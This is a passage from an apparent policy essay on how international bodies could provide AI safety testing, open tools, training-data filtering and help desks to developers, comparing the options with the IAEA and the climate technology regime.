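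One difficulty is measuring safety improvements. Scientists can test the air for a banned chemical, but nobody can observe that the chance of a rare mistake has fallen by two percentage points. The fund would pay for completed tests instead, and some developers would choose the easiest ones.

Bargaining power is another problem. Maas and Villalobos discuss a proposal by Stafford and Trager in which countries far behind in AI stop racing in return for a share of the technology. A clinic isn't racing, so it can't make that offer. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that benefit-sharing is more likely to reinforce American and Chinese power than to reduce it. Countries that depended on the fund might have to accept rules that suited its donors, while a well-funded developer elsewhere could ignore the fund.

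#### A shared testing service

Suppose 1,000 developers adapt 20 original models. At $12,000 a model, the average for Stanford's HELM tests, testing the originals would cost $240,000, while testing all 1,000 adapted versions would cost $12 million. A shared testing service could also keep dangerous test questions secret. It wouldn't need permission to test open-weight models, since testers can download the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

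The IAEA sends advisory missions that independently assess how well prepared a country's regulators are for a nuclear programme. These missions are less intrusive than the agency's weapons inspections, and Maas and Villalobos report one scholar's view that they hold better lessons for AI.

But a central service would miss many local failures, and its results would become less reliable once developers fine-tuned the models. If it reported publicly that a model gives unusually good help with weapons, it would warn careful developers, but attackers would also learn which model to download.

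#### Maintained open tools

Ten engineers at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or $300 per developer if 5,000 developers used their work. The total would hardly rise if another 5,000 joined. Funding the engineers would not require a treaty. Blomquist and colleagues describe how a state can gain enough from a public good to pay for it alone, whatever others contribute. Britain's funding of Inspect looks like an example.

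Another UNCTAD proposal suits safety techniques better than its CTCN-style hub. It would connect collections of open AI data and software around the world through common standards, and trusted hubs would check quality and security. For safety techniques, these collections could include prompts checked by native speakers, a record of known marking errors, and filters with their results in each language.

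Free tools mostly reach people who already want to use them and know how, and a single funder can change its priorities or stop paying. A widely used tool can also spread a mistake to many users. UNCTAD cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices in July 2024. A flaw in a popular safety-testing program would be harder to notice, because thousands of developers could receive falsely reassuring scores.

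#### Safety at the source

A company that filters its training data before releasing a model protects everyone who downloads it, including developers who would never contact a help desk. There are far fewer such companies than developers using their models. Experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that the protection can also survive ordinary fine-tuning. Ho and colleagues' Safety Project could develop better methods of this kind, and the baseline models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's recommendations could use them.

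However, the companies have to agree, and several can already afford to do more about safety than they do. An international centre has no authority over Alibaba or Mistral, though governments could refuse to buy or promote models without basic protections. Attackers could still use older models. The original developer would also decide what information everyone else's models may contain or provide. For example, a filter that removes dangerous biology might remove something an epidemiologist in Lagos needs.

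### One new body or several existing ones?

A new institution could take a long time to become useful. The IAEA began work in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961 and gained stronger powers to verify compliance only in 1997. Maas and Villalobos add that governments now tend to extend existing bodies or sign nonbinding agreements instead of founding organisations by treaty. The climate regime moved faster than the nuclear one, but governments were still discussing the terms for hosting the Technology Mechanism's centre in 2012, two years after they had agreed to create the mechanism.

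After a workshop with experts on aviation, nuclear power, finance and science, Microsoft concluded in *Global Governance* (2024) that governments should ask which functions AI needs instead of looking for the best institution to copy. A company that sells AI may well prefer this approach to a powerful new regulator, but the argument fits safety techniques. Dangerous tests need to be secret, open tools need to be public, and a help desk needs people who live near its users and speak their languages.

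Existing organisations could take on much of this work. AI safety institutes already have the expertise and security for dangerous tests. Nonprofits such as Meridian Labs maintain tools. The UN-backed network of AI centres has members across Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America, and could answer requests if it hired people who knew how to test models. At the network's launch, Chinese diplomat Shen Jian called for more concrete and sustainable cooperation on training and other needs of developing countries, according to Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026). A help desk would be one way to provide such cooperation.

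The argument for a single body is that it would be responsible for the whole job. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses the possibility that AI governance will be split among overlapping organisations with none in charge. A team of four might not know which one to ask, and each organisation could assume that another was keeping the Hausa test questions up to date. A shared contact address that forwarded requests would solve the first problem, but the second would require the organisations to agree in writing on who maintains what.

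Dividing the work could also separate advice from funding, as the climate regime does. Safety techniques are often cheap enough to avoid this. If a help desk could spend up to $5,000 on a request without asking another fund, it could pay for the Nairobi team's entire $2,747 test.
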